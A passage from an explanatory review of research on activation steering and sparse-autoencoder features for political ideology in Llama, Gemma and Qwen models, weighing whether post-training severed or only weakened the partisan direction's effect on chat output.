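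The feature counts are weak support for that conclusion. They include every feature that was active on a political question, whatever it represents, and they depend on how many features can be active at once in each autoencoder. The Llama autoencoder was trained on the base model, and Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the autoencoders' training could affect the comparison. The accuracy of Tam's probe also shows that the same Llama model represents much partisan information. The removal experiment provides better evidence, but the researchers note that some of the new failures may reflect a general loss of capability. Removing 71 equally active features unrelated to politics would help to test this.

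Llama may also be easier to disrupt. In *SAIF* (2025), a study of steering models to follow instructions, steering worked across a range ten times wider in Gemma 2 models than in Llama 3.1 8B. The study did not concern politics, but it suggests that steering strong enough to change Gemma's answer could simply disrupt Llama's. Either way, Llama's later layers respond to political steering, although the output is often a refusal. Kabir and colleagues did not steer either base model, so they can't show whether post-training taught Llama this response.

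### Pushes to the left and to the right

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) used Kim and colleagues' method to test whether the same kind of intervention affects tasks other than writing opinions. Zhang tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

In the first task, the models classified 240 policy statements as liberal or conservative. Llama 2 labelled most of them conservative when pushed to the left and liberal when pushed to the right, as if the push had shifted the reference point for its labels. Qwen usually showed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B usually did the reverse, labelling more statements liberal when pushed to the left.

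When Zhang steered Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the push and the labels was 0.88 with 8 heads steered, 0.43 with 16, −0.55 with 32, 0.94 with 64 and 0.83 with 96. Each correlation comes from only seven averages, one for each strength, so it has to exceed about 0.75 in size to be statistically significant. The three largest positive correlations pass that threshold, but the negative one at 32 heads does not and could be noise.

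In the second task, the models chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump while playing a liberal or a conservative. The liberal persona overwhelmingly favoured Biden whichever way the models were steered. It had little room to move further left, but it did not move right either, which suggests that the persona in the prompt outweighed the steering. With the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 8B moved in the expected direction, Llama 2 moved in the opposite one, and Qwen hardly changed. Zhang suggests that voting may depend on information, such as social identity, that lies outside the direction learned from legislators.

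The third task, which only Llama 2 performed, was to rewrite the policy statements in neutral language. Leftward pushes made the rewritten text more liberal, with phrases such as "systemic oppression", and it stayed fluent. Rightward pushes made it more conservative but often less coherent. In the labelling task, however, rightward pushes had the stronger effect. The asymmetry therefore depends on the task, and the results do not show that chat models are simply harder to push to the right.

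Zhang suspects that both pretraining and post-training contribute to these asymmetries, but the study included no base models, so it cannot separate their effects. A model that starts left of centre may respond unequally to equal steering in each direction, whichever stage of training caused its lean. All three of Kim and colleagues' models started left of centre, as their essays leaned liberal without steering.

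### Severed or weakened

The evidence suggests that post-training weakened the path from the partisan direction to the chat model's text but did not sever it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushes along that direction changed the text of the same model that Tam later described as disconnected, which would not have happened if the path had been severed. Zhang's voting task provides separate evidence from that model, although it used attention heads. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports that similar pushes shifted Political Compass answers in five languages, and it too tested only chat models.

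The evidence for weakening is much narrower, since it comes only from Tam's single-feature examples. Two other changes could produce the same result even if the readout had not weakened.

Minder and colleagues found longer activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base version. If the same is true of Llama 3.1 8B, a push of 6 is a smaller share of the chat model's activation than of the base model's, so we expect it to have less effect.

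The other is a different starting point. The toy example treated stance as a smooth quantity, but a model starting a text has to choose between, say, a partisan opening and a balanced one. Suppose the log-odds of the partisan opening are 0 in the base model and −4 in the chat model, and a push adds the same amount to both. A push of 1.5 raises the chance of a partisan opening from 50% to 82% in the base model, but only from 2% to 8% in the chat model. A push of 6 raises the chat model's chance to 88%. The small push therefore seems to work only in the base model, even though both models respond equally strongly to the direction.

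This second explanation fits the results across these studies. Kim and colleagues and Zhang supplied the beginning of each answer, and Tam's earlier prompts seem to have been plain text. In these cases, the chat model had less opportunity to choose a balanced opening, and steering changed its politics. In *The Neutral Mask*, the chat model could begin its own reply, and single-feature steering mostly failed. Post-training may have given the model a strong preference for balanced openings without much reducing the partisan direction's influence on later words. Tam also steered each model along the whole direction, at strengths from −6 to 6, and generated 60 texts from each. These texts are not among her published examples, but they could show whether the chat model only needs stronger steering.
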